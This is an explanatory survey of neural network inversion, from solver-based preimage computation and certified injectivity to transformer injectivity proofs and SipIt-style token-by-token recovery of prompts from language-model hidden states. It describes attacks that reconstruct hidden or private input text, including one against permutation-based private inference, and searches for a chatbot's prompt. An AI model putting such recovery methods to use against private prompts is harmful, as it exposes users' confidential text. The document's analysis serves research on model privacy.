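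A solver also enforces side conditions strictly. Ansari and colleagues inverted a network that predicts the shape of a snake-like soft robot from the stretching of 40 edges. For 1,000 random targets, the solver put the tip exactly on the target and kept the robot's vertices clear of an obstacle, in 9.2 seconds on average. Gradient descent with a penalty for the obstacle also avoided it, but missed the targets by 0.031 on average. The solver's match is exact only in the network's predictions, which approximate the robot's physics.

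The inputs can also be whole numbers. In another task, the thickness of a tiny particle's shells could only change in steps of 10 nanometres. Searching among the allowed thicknesses gave an average error of 19.47, compared with 30.30 when solving for arbitrary thicknesses and then rounding them, even though the solution before rounding was optimal. Gradient methods for text run the same risk when they replace a continuous vector with the nearest token.

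Size is the main limit. Ansari and colleagues found that reaching a gap of zero is impractical for networks larger than about four layers of 150 units. A network with 12 layers of 50 units took less than a minute despite having the same total, so the number of units is not the only factor. For larger networks, the researchers combine gradient descent, which quickly finds good inputs, with the solver, which raises the relaxed minimum and so shows how far from optimal the answer could be. Language models are too large for this approach. The encoding also doesn't fit them, because their attention layers multiply activations by one another and so are not piecewise linear.

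### Proving that no second input exists

A gap of zero rules out a closer input but not another one that is equally close. To look for collisions directly, Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, put two copies of the same network into one program:

maximise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) = f(x′), with x and x′ in a region B.

If the maximum is zero, the network is injective on B. If it is larger, the solver returns two different inputs with the same output. Fixing x′ at a chosen input tests only whether any other input in B has the same output. Cui and colleagues repeat the test on larger and smaller regions around a chosen centre to narrow down the largest one without a collision.

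They tried this on a random network with one input, two hidden layers of ten units and one output. The network was injective within 0.322 of the input −1, meaning that no two inputs in that range gave the same output. No other input within 0.553 of −1 gave the same output as −1. The first distance can never be larger than the second, because injectivity requires different outputs for every pair of inputs, not only for pairs that include −1.

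Cui and colleagues also tested a more useful case, a trained network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs. It predicts how an oscillating system will move over a short time. Two different starting states of the real system never lead to the same state after the same time, so the network would be wrong if it gave two inputs the same output. They certified that the network is injective on the square where both inputs lie between -3.08 and 3.08. The training data came from the square between -3 and 3, so no two inputs in the training range give the same output.

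The same kind of program can compare what information two networks retain. Cui and colleagues pruned nine copies of this network by setting 40% to 60% of the weights to zero, as engineers do to save memory. For each copy, they looked for two inputs that gave the same output in the copy but different outputs in the original. If a region contains no such pair, the copy's output still determines the original's there. The largest such region reached 4.55 from the origin for one copy but only 2.65 for another, which is less than the training range.

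These certificates are the strongest possible evidence about collisions, but the networks are tiny. Using two copies of a network also doubles the number of binary variables, and Cui and colleagues give no running times. The certificates don't provide a margin, and because solvers compute with rounded numbers, they cannot reliably distinguish nearly equal outputs.

### From one input to the whole preimage

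Once every hidden unit in a ReLU network is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and ordinary algebra can invert it. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022) uses this to find all the inputs that give an output. The method splits the network into linear cases and solves each by Gaussian elimination. If a case has more unknowns than equations, the method leaves some input elements free and expresses the others in terms of them. An engineer can then choose a solution that is possible in practice, whereas a method that returns only one input may return an unusable one.

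Lei and colleagues give the two-layer example max(0, max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) − max(0, 3x₁ + x₂)). Suppose the target is 1. If both hidden units are on, the solutions are x₂ = 2x₁ + 1 for x₁ ≥ −0.2. If only the unit for x₁ + 2x₂ is on, the solutions are x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 for x₁ ≤ −0.2. The output cannot be 1 when that unit is off. The preimage is a line with one bend, at (−0.2, 0.6), so the midpoint between two solutions need not be a solution.

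Two hidden units allow four cases, but the 400 units of the four-ink network allow up to 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰. Nancy and colleagues conclude that the exact method takes exponential time and is impractical for large networks. They suggest restricting the set of solutions to make the method faster.

Finding a box that is guaranteed to contain the whole preimage takes less computation than describing the preimage in full. Suppose a mixed-integer solver is looking for the smallest x₁ that gives the target, and the user stops it early. If the best input so far has x₁ = 1.3 and the relaxed minimum is 0.8, the true minimum lies between these two numbers. Using the relaxed bounds on the smallest and largest value of each input element gives the box. Lu and colleagues' method could not provide such a box.

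Ansari and colleagues compute the same kind of bounds on hidden units, so their running times show roughly how long this takes. Bounding every unit took 3.5 seconds for two layers of 50 units and about five and a half minutes for four layers of 100. For a network with four layers of 500 units followed by several convolutional layers, it took 3.64 hours on a cluster with 256 processor cores. The time limit on each run keeps the total time down, but stopping a run earlier may give a looser bound.

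### Binarised networks as logical formulas

Some networks for small devices use only 1 and −1 for their weights and the signals between layers. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) showed how to translate such a binarised network exactly into a logical formula. A satisfiability solver can then search for values that make the formula true.

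One of their examples is a unit with two inputs, each 1 or −1, and weights of 1 and −1. After adding a bias and rescaling the sum, the unit outputs 1 if

0.06(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) + 0.106 ≥ 0,

and −1 otherwise. This simplifies to x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27. The difference can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the condition fails only when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. If 1 means true and −1 means false, the unit computes "x₁ or not-x₂", and the decimals have disappeared without any approximation. A unit with many inputs has to count how many of them agree with its weights, and the formula needs extra variables for the counting.

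*Network Inversion of Binarised Neural Nets* (Suhail, Chakraborty and Sethi, 2024) used this translation for inversion. The network had 100 inputs for a 10 × 10 black-and-white digit, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, and was about 75% accurate. Even at that size, the formula had more than 60,000 variables and 100,000 clauses. Suhail and colleagues added the requirement that the label be 2 and drew 100 solutions with CMSGen, a program designed to sample a formula's solutions roughly evenly. The network labelled all the resulting images 2, as the formula guaranteed, but several looked nothing like a 2 or like anything in the training data.

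Almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images are noise, and the network has to give each of them one of ten labels. As with the backward pass, noisy samples therefore reveal little about how well the network has learned the shapes of digits. Suhail and colleagues regard these samples as errors that would be dangerous in safety-critical uses. The samples do support their proposal to add an eleventh label for garbage and retrain the network on such images.

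In their other experiment, Suhail and colleagues used a poorly trained network for 5 × 5 images that had not labelled any image 8. When they required the label to be 8, the solver found that the formula had no solution, which proves that no possible image gets that label from this network. Sampling could not have proved this, but testing every image could have, since 25 black-and-white pixels allow only about 34 million images. With 100 pixels there are about 10³⁰ images, and a solver is the only realistic way to get such a proof.

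Proving that no suitable input exists is easier when the search covers a smaller region. Narodytska and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that would make a binarised network misclassify it. On a network with five fully connected layers, for up to 95% of the images they considered, their method either found such a change or proved that none existed.

### Evolving a population of inputs

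Evolutionary search uses trial and error instead of constraints. To find an input that makes the layer max(0, x₁ + x₂) output 5, the program might start with the random inputs (0, 6), (4, 3), (1, 1) and (−2, −2). Their outputs are 6, 7, 2 and 0, which miss the target by 1, 2, 3 and 5. The program selects (0, 6) and (4, 3) as parents because they have the smallest errors. It then combines them, perhaps by averaging them to get (2, 4.5), which misses by 1.5. It also makes copies with small random changes, called mutations. For example, (0, 6) might become (0, 5.2), which misses by 0.2. The best of the old and new inputs form the next population, and the cycle repeats.

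The evolutionary search program needs only the network's outputs, so an input such as (−2, −2), where gradient descent would be stuck, drops out of the population. *Genetic Algorithms and Neural Networks* (Reed and Marks, 1992) recommends genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary search, for noisy, non-linear problems with many dimensions.

A population can also return many members of a preimage at once. If selection depends only on the error, however, the survivors tend to descend from a few early successes and end up close together. To cover the preimage, selection must also favour inputs far from their neighbours. In *An evolutionary algorithm for function inversion and boundary marking* (1995), Reed and Marks presented an algorithm that spreads its points evenly over the surface f(x) = c. One application was power system security. If f measures how secure an operating state is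 and c is the lowest acceptable value, the surface is the edge of the safe region, and operators want to know where all of it lies.

Jensen, Reed and colleagues (1999) surveyed such methods and their uses, including sonar and control, in *Inversion of feedforward neural networks*. To handle side conditions, they alternate between finding an input that gives the target and moving it to satisfy the conditions. Each new inversion starts from the moved input, and the process repeats until both requirements hold. They report that this works in many cases, but a complete solver would also detect when no input can satisfy both.

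Covering a preimage evenly is feasible only when the network has few inputs. Lu and colleagues' digit network takes 256 pixels as input and has four outputs, so a preimage typically has 252 dimensions. Placing two points along each dimension would take 2²⁵², or about 10⁷⁶, points. A preimage can also consist of separate pieces, and a population that has settled on one may never find the others. The points it returns would still be correct and evenly spaced, so they would not show that other pieces were missing.

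Ansari and colleagues compared a genetic algorithm with their solver on the same task, which was to choose a limited number of inks from a library of 44 to match a colour. There are more than two billion ways to choose ten. The genetic algorithm's answers varied over ten runs, while the solver always found the optimum and took less time than the repeated runs. The genetic algorithm only chose the inks, and a separate optimiser set their amounts with no guarantee of finding the best mixture, which may explain part of the difference. The solver's advantage also depends on the network being small enough for the solver to finish.

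*Neural network explanation using inversion* (Saad and Wunsch, 2006) uses inversion to express a network's behaviour as rules that a person can read. Its algorithm, HYPINV, can invert the network by gradient descent or evolutionary search. The rules are hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries such as 2x₁ + x₂ = 3, with one class on each side. Inversion can find inputs where the output lies exactly between two classes, and a hyperplane through such a point approximates the network's boundary nearby. More hyperplanes can follow a curved boundary more closely, but they make the rules harder to read. HYPINV lets the user choose this balance, and Saad and Wunsch say the rules can match the network as closely as desired. A match on realistic inputs can still leave behaviour on other inputs undetected, as the impossible iris flowers showed.

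### Searching for a face through a generator

Evolutionary search is more likely to produce a face when it evolves the short vector that a generator turns into an image, rather than the image's pixels. Random changes to pixels mostly add noise, and classifiers accept many noisy images. The program keeps the vectors whose images the classifier scores highest for a chosen person. Reinforcement learning can replace the evolutionary loop, learning by trial and error which changes raise the score. Both methods need only the classifier's outputs. Similar searches can look for the prompt behind a chatbot's answers.

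Even a perfect search of this kind would find a typical member of the class rather than a particular photograph. The classifier is trained to give a high score to every picture of the same person, whatever the lighting, pose or background. The search therefore favors features that distinguish this person from the others, not details specific to one picture. If two vectors produce different pictures with the same score, the score provides no basis for choosing between them.

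The generator acts as a strong prior, filling in the remaining details based on the faces it was trained on. A convincing smile or hairstyle in the result may come entirely from the generator, so it isn't evidence that the classifier retained that feature. To recover one photograph, the search would need a target computed from that photograph and detailed enough to distinguish it from other pictures of the same person.

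## Do different texts always give different hidden states?

A language model predicts the next token from its last hidden state, the vector at the final token. In the smallest GPT-2 this vector has 768 numbers, however long the text is. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost never give the same vector in an idealised model that computes with exact real numbers. This needed proof because the model's layers average vectors together and rescale them, and both operations can turn different inputs into the same result.

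The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and most current chatbots. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which mix in weighted averages of the vectors at earlier positions, and layers that transform each vector separately. The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and that training takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the trained model gives a different last hidden state to every text that fits in its context window, the longest input it accepts. Earlier work had proved this only for the hidden states at all positions taken together, and only before training.

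### Why a collision needs an exact coincidence

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose its hidden state for the prompt (x₁, x₂) is θx₁ + x₂. The prompts (1, 2) and (3, 1) give θ + 2 and 3θ + 1, which are equal only if θ is 0.5. If θ is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of drawing 0.5 is zero. Any two different prompts give the same hidden state for at most one value of θ, so with finitely many prompts, the probability of drawing any such value is still zero.

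Nikolaou and colleagues show that a transformer's hidden states are real-analytic functions of its weights, which means that near any setting of the weights, a convergent power series gives the hidden state exactly. Matrix products, the exponentials in attention and smooth activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic, and so is any chain of them. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, is also real-analytic because its formula includes a small positive constant that prevents division by zero.

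For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the last hidden state of s when the model has weights θ, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly at the weights where h is zero. An analytic function that is zero throughout some small region is zero everywhere, because its power series in that region determines its values everywhere else. A stronger version of this fact implies that h is zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve has no area.

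A single setting of the weights with h(θ) > 0 rules out the first possibility, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one for any two prompts. They set the weights of all the layers to zero if the prompts differ in length or in their last token. Each layer then passes its input on unchanged, so the last hidden state is the vector for the last token plus the vector for its position. They can choose these vectors so that the sum differs between the two prompts.

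"The cat sat" and "The dog sat" have the same length and the same last token, so their last hidden states can differ only if information about the second word reaches the third position. For such pairs, the construction switches on one attention head, a unit that computes one weighted average. At "sat", the head puts nearly all its weight on the second position, where it picks up a non-zero vector for "cat" and zero for "dog", so the last hidden states differ. The context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the union of the exceptional sets for all pairs still has measure zero.

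Training could undo this by moving the weights into the exceptional set. In the one-weight model, suppose the loss is (θ − 0.5)²/2. Its gradient is θ − 0.5, so a step of size 1 takes every starting weight to 0.5, where the two prompts have the same hidden state. A step of size 0.9 takes θ to 0.1θ + 0.45, which equals 0.5 only if θ was already 0.5.

The determinant of a training step's Jacobian gives the factor by which the step scales volumes near θ. A step can map a region with volume into a set of measure zero only where this determinant is zero. The determinant is an analytic function of the weights, so one non-zero value again proves that it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with all weights at zero and get (1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ, where η is the step size, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and w is the difference between a uniform distribution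 over tokens and the distribution the model is being trained to give. The length of w is always below 1, so any step size below 1 gives a positive determinant. The same argument applies to every later step, including steps computed from small batches of data. Random weights already have the guarantee, so injectivity is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

### Where the proof stops

ReLU is not analytic, because it is zero for every negative input but not for positive ones. If the one-weight model computed max(0, θ) × x₁, all prompts would give zero whenever θ was negative, which happens half the time when θ is drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. This proof therefore does not cover ReLU transformers, though collisions may be just as rare in a large one as in one with GELU. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the activation functions in modern language models are all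 analytic.

They also describe how to build a collision by hand. If two tokens have exactly the same vector in the model's table, swapping one for the other never changes a hidden state. Two positions with identical position vectors can also cause collisions, if the other weights suppress every other signal of word order. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) note in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that an attention layer without positional information gives the same result for an input and for that input written twice. Attention computes averages, and "yes no" and "yes no yes no" contain the same words in the same proportions, so their averages agree.

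The starting weights must come from a distribution with a density, but developers commonly start the scales in layer normalisation at exactly 1 and the biases at exactly 0. This matters little for an untrained model, because the constructions that separate two prompts also work with those values. The argument about training would need an extension, because it assumes that every weight starts out random.

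*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last-token state at every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the widely used Adam optimiser. The argument does not cover clipping large gradients or training in low precision, although both are common.

The theorem also gives no lower limit for the margin. With a step size of 0.9, the weight in the one-weight model gets ten times closer to 0.5 at every step, so a weight that started 0.1 away is 10⁻²¹ away after 20 steps. The two hidden states still differ, but ordinary computer arithmetic would store them as the same number. But when von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the margins, measured relative to the typical size of the hidden states, fluctuated within a narrow band and showed no steady decline.

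### Next-token probabilities

Different hidden states could still lead to the same next-token probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the layer normalisation just before the logits removes differences in scale. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that such collisions also have probability zero. The paper needs this result to argue that an unlimited number of a model's answers would identify the system prompt that produced them.

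The probabilities are also an analytic function of the weights, so for each pair of prompts the proof again needs only one setting of the weights that gives them different probabilities. Hu and colleagues add a final weight matrix to the earlier construction. Its first row is the normalised hidden state of one prompt, its second row is that of the other, and the remaining rows are zero. The first token in the vocabulary then has the highest logit for one prompt, and the second token has the highest logit for the other, so the two sets of probabilities differ. The earlier argument about training applies unchanged.

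This extension makes all the same assumptions as the original theorem, including exact real numbers. It also applies to the complete list of probabilities. A user who sees only the five most likely tokens, or only the token the model chose, has much less information, and different prompts often lead to the same answer.

### More texts than hidden states

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a hidden state has only finitely many possible values. A hidden state of 768 numbers with 16 bits each has 12,288 bits, and so at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. Identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits. Identifying a sequence of 787 tokens therefore takes slightly more than 12,288 bits, so there are more such sequences than possible hidden states, and some of them must share a hidden state. At GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, there are on average more than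 2³⁷⁰⁰ sequences for each possible hidden state.

With 32 bits per number, sequences outnumber the possible hidden states only at lengths of about 1,574 tokens or more, and GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024. Injectivity is therefore possible, but the count doesn't make it likely. If the hidden states of all 787-token sequences fell at random among the 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible values, some would probably coincide, just as two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. At 1,024 tokens, all the hidden states could differ only if they were spaced far more evenly than chance would make them.

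Larger hidden states don't solve the problem, because context windows have grown even more. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Collisions are certain once texts reach about 3,900 tokens with 16 bits per number, or about 7,700 tokens with 32 bits. The model accepts roughly 128,000 tokens, so at full context length some different texts must give the same hidden state.

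None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about real numbers. The weights that a computer can store form a finite set, which has measure zero, so every model ever run could lie in the exceptional set and the theorem would still be true.

Nearly all the sequences in this count are gibberish, however. If ordinary English needed 5 bits per token, there would be about 2⁵¹²⁰ English texts of 1,024 tokens, far fewer than the 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible values of a hidden state stored as 16-bit numbers. Counting alone therefore doesn't prove that any two English texts of this length share a hidden state.

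Meyer and colleagues prove a related limit for the texts a model can produce. They assume that the model cannot distinguish two inputs that round to the same point on a grid with spacing ε. If a prompt consists of m vectors, each with d numbers between −r and r, it can lead to at most

(1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ

different output texts. The number of possible texts of n tokens grows exponentially with n, so beyond a certain length, which is proportional to m, there are texts that no prompt of m vectors can produce. The share of texts within reach then shrinks exponentially. With a stronger assumption about precision, they also derive a fixed limit that holds for prompts of any length.

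These limits apply to the number of different outputs. They don't show that two prompts share a hidden state, because prompts with different hidden states can both lead to "Yes". The limit for prompts of m tokens is also far larger than the number of such prompts in any realistic model, so it doesn't force any two of them to share an output. The limit for prompts of any length does imply that infinitely many prompts share an output, but Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers only the finite set of prompts that fit in a context window.

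Experiments by Meyer and colleagues suggest that a vector holds much less in practice than a count of its bits allows. They kept a model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a few input vectors that would make it output a chosen text. In Pythia-1B, a small open model, each additional vector allowed about 137 more tokens of output. Across seven models, the theoretical limit was between about 8 and 20 times the measured one. Gradient descent may have missed some vectors that would have worked, and the experiments tested input vectors rather than last hidden states. Still, the result suggests that different texts could begin to share a hidden state well before 787 tokens.

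### Searching for collisions in trained models

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They treated a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none in any layer of any model. These are the smallest distances they report for six models, the last two of which had weights rounded to 4 bits:

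| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Even the smallest of these is a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow with depth. Most of this growth seems to be a change of scale, though Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that deeper layers sharpen the differences between prompts. Hidden states also get longer with depth, and when von Strauss divided the margins by the typical size of the hidden states in each layer, the results stayed roughly the same. If a layer multiplied every hidden state by ten, the distances would be ten times larger, but so would the rounding errors, because computers round large numbers more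 coarsely than small ones.

In a second test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting hidden states. They again found no collision. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That total fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens if each continuation is compared only with other continuations of the same prompt. For GPT-2's smaller vocabulary, the same method gives only about 12.6 billion pairs.

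The total for Gemma also implies that the two prompts in each pair differ only in their last token. This case matters for the SipIt algorithm, which recovers a text token by token. Comparing such prompts is a weaker test of whether the last hidden state preserves an early word, because the last token's own vector enters the calculation directly, while information about earlier words has to pass through attention.

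A further test used prompts designed to have the same answer, such as translation exercises. The models still gave these prompts different hidden states, even though the correct next token was the same for each. The smallest last-layer distances for English-to-French translation were 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.3 in Mistral-7B and 17.3 in Phi-4-mini.

All these distances come from samples, and adding prompts to a sample can lower the minimum distance but never raise it. The true margin over all possible prompts is therefore at most the measured one, and could be much smaller. Nikolaou and colleagues also didn't use the weights to search for two prompts with nearly equal hidden states. Such a search can find collisions that sampling misses. A random ReLU layer, for example, can give different outputs for typical inputs and still have collisions among other inputs.

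### Rounding the weights and rounding the hidden states

Developers often store a model's numbers with only 8 or 4 bits each to save memory, which is called quantisation. Nikolaou and colleagues repeated their collision test on three models with quantised weights and found no collisions. They also say that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance, but their own figures for the last layer only partly support this:

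| Model | 32-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

The claim holds for all three models at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the distance more than doubles only for Phi-4-mini. It grows by a factor of 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Mistral.

The 32-bit values also differ from the last-layer distances in the earlier table, which are 0.620 for Llama, 1.274 for Mistral and 9.020 for Phi-4-mini. The two tables may use different samples of prompts, or there may be a copying error, because 1.274 appears for Mistral in the earlier table and for Llama in this one. Measured from the earlier values, Llama's distance would more than triple at 4 bits, but Mistral's would grow by only 37%. Either way, a larger distance would be an improvement only if the hidden states had not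 grown by the same factor.

Quantising the weights is a mild test of injectivity, because the quantised network can still produce finely graded hidden states. If a network multiplies its input by 0.52, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 give 0.52, 1.04 and 1.56. Rounding the weight to 0.5 gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are still all different. Rounding the original results to whole numbers instead gives 1, 1 and 2, so the first two inputs collide. Coarse weights can also cause collisions, for example if two tokens' vectors round to the same values, but they don't directly merge nearby hidden states.

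Von Strauss ran the harder test by rounding the hidden states of Llama-3 and Qwen models, using texts from film reviews and the web. No prompts collided at 8 bits, or when the only rounding came from the models' 16-bit format. At 4 bits, a few prompts collided, mostly in deeper layers.

The margin determines how much change a set of hidden states can always withstand. If the two closest states are a distance m apart and each moves by less than m/2, they cannot meet. If each may move by m/2, both can land on the midpoint. Rounding to a grid with spacing δ moves each number by at most δ/2, and so moves a vector of d numbers by at most √d × δ/2. Rounding is therefore guaranteed to cause no collisions if

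δ < m/√d.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a measured last-layer distance of 0.620, so rounding with any spacing below about 0.0097 keeps the sampled prompts' last-layer states different. A larger spacing doesn't necessarily cause collisions, although Von Strauss treats this limit as the point where they begin. For example, the one-number states 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart, but rounding them to multiples of 1.5 gives 0 and 1.5, which are still different.

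A likely cause of the collisions at 4 bits is that a few entries in the hidden state are much larger than the rest. If 16 evenly spaced levels have to cover the range from −100 to 100, they are more than 13 apart, so entries such as 0.2 and 0.3 round to the same level. Two prompts whose hidden states differ only by such small amounts could then collide. A shortage of possible values cannot explain the collisions, because 16 values per entry allow 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ different hidden states in a model of Llama-3.1-8B's size, and the sample began with only 100,000 texts.

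Longer prompts also appear harder to separate. Von Strauss divided the distance between two hidden states by the number of positions at which the prompts have different tokens, and found that the lowest of these ratios fall as prompts get longer. Attention may be partly responsible, since it averages over tokens and changing one in a thousand barely changes the average. But the measure could also produce much of the decline. Unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so the divisor is about ten times as large for texts of 1,000 tokens as for texts of 100, and the ratio falls even if the hidden states stay equally far apart. In GPT-2, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between hidden states rises with prompt length over the first few tokens and then levels off.

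## Recovering text exactly by trying candidate tokens

Even if no two texts produce the same hidden states, recovering a text from its hidden states still requires a method. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the text one token at a time from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It can start at the first position because each hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it.

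### One position at a time

Suppose the first t − 1 tokens are known. SipIt appends a candidate token to them, runs the model up to the chosen layer, and compares the new hidden state at position t with the observed one. It tries candidates until the two states match within a set tolerance, then keeps the matching token and moves on to position t + 1.

A toy model with three tokens shows the procedure. The tokens a, b and c have the values 1, 2 and 4, and the hidden state at each position is the token's value plus half the previous hidden state. The text "b c a" then has the hidden states 2, 5 and 3.5. At the first position, the three candidates give 1, 2 and 4, so the token must be b. After b, they give 2, 3 and 5, so the second token is c. After "b c", they give 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5, so the third is a. This takes at most nine checks, although there are 27 possible texts of three tokens. The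 prefix must be known to identify a token from its hidden state, because b gives 2 at the first position and a gives 2 after b.

For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the search needs at most 20 × 50,257 checks, or about 1.005 million. Trying tokens in random order takes about half that many on average. Nikolaou and colleagues call this linear time because the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each check also takes slightly longer as the text grows, because attention averages over more positions.

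Their injectivity theorem implies that, with probability one, only the right token matches at each position.

### How much error the search can tolerate

Requiring the hidden states to match exactly would often reject the right token. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can vary between runs on a GPU. The same model can therefore give slightly different hidden states for the same text.

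The search succeeds if the tolerance is at least as large as the error and smaller than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two candidates at that position. At the first position of the toy model, the candidates' states are 1, 2 and 4, so Δ is 1. An observed state of 1.7 is 0.3 from b and 0.7 from a. With a tolerance of 0.4, the program accepts only b. With 0.2 it accepts nothing, and with 0.8 it accepts whichever of a and b it tries first.

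Each correctly recovered token is exact, so the next position starts from the true prefix and small errors do not accumulate. A wrong token is more harmful because the search then compares every later state with candidates that follow the wrong prefix.

Nobody knows the margin in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no candidate passes, or choosing the tolerance from the hidden states of known texts. The program could also try the whole vocabulary and keep the nearest candidate. This method finds the correct token whenever the error is below Δ/2 and needs no tolerance, but it always takes the maximum number of checks.

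### Which candidates to try first

The two versions of SipIt differ only in the order in which they try candidates. One tries them in random order, and the faster one uses gradients to guide the order. The faster version puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token and takes one gradient step to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the target. It then tries the token whose vector is nearest to the adjustable one. If that token fails, the program takes another step and tries the nearest untested token. After every 50 candidates, it resets the adjustable vector to that of the nearest untested token.

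A search can also be fast without gradients. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) described the same position-by-position search some months before SipIt. Its search tries candidates in order of the probability a language model assigns them, given the text recovered so far. After "The cat sat on the", it would try "mat" long before "parliament". This ordering reduced the average number of candidates tried per position from half the vocabulary to about 100, and the time to recover a 50-token text from many hours to about two minutes.

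They tested the search on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, using hidden states from six different layers. It recovered every text exactly from every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and between 99.7% and 100% of the texts from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer. The rare errors came mostly from unexpected line breaks and hyphens, and from accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". In these cases, the language model ranked a wrong token above the right one, and the wrong token's state was within the tolerance. The right token usually had a smaller error, so searching the whole vocabulary would have avoided most of these mistakes.

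Nikolaou and colleagues write that this earlier method has to score every token in the vocabulary before choosing one. But the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in May 2025 stops at the first match, as SipIt does, and scores the whole vocabulary only if no token matches. The difference is that SipIt comes with a proof, though the proof holds only for exact real numbers.

### Tests on GPT-2 and larger models

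Nikolaou and colleagues tested both versions of SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ninety per cent of the prompts were meaningful sentences and the rest were random tokens. Both versions recovered every prompt exactly. The gradient-ordered version took an average of about 28 seconds per prompt, and the random-order version took about 3,890 seconds.

That is a factor of about 140, not the "several orders of magnitude" that Nikolaou and colleagues claim. Even this factor may come partly from the implementation. About 500,000 checks in 3,890 seconds is roughly 130 per second, which suggests the program ran them one by one. The checks at one position do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor could run many at once.

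In the same test, the gradient-based method HardPrompts recovered nothing, even though Nikolaou and colleagues had replaced its usual objective with the distance to the observed hidden states. A likely reason is that HardPrompts adjusts all the tokens of a prompt together, so it never has a correct prefix to build on.

SipIt also recovered every prompt in three sets of 50, where each prompt was 100 tokens long. It took an average of 146 seconds per prompt for text from GPT-2's training data, 129 for Wikipedia and 107 for random tokens. That is 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per token, about the same as for the 20-token prompts. SipIt does not depend on a prior over likely text, since it also recovered the random tokens. Ordering candidates by likelihood would help little with random tokens or a randomly generated password.

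The total running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, even though each check takes longer at deeper layers because the candidate has to pass through more of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that the gradients lead to the right token in fewer steps when the target comes from a deep layer.

They also inverted two larger models whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits. The test used 50 prompts of ten tokens, and SipIt recovered them all:

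| Model | Vocabulary | Share of vocabulary tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.19% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 128,000 | 0.21% | 549 seconds |

These shares correspond to about 60 candidates per token for Mistral and 270 for Llama. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the work grows in proportion to the vocabulary. Two models are weak evidence for that, but their shares were almost the same, 0.21% and 0.22%, in a separate test without the rounding.

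The test is weaker evidence of robustness to noise. The description suggests that the same rounded model produced both the target states and the candidates' states. If so, the rounding affected both equally and created no mismatch for the tolerance to allow for. A harder test would take the target states from the rounded model and run the candidates through the original one.

### Compared with continuous search

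Słowikowski and Majewski compared SipIt with their gradient method, which finishes adjusting a continuous vector before it tries any real token. They ran the released SipIt code on the same 100 ten-token web snippets, which also makes their study an independent check of SipIt:

| Method | Exact recovery | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 seconds |
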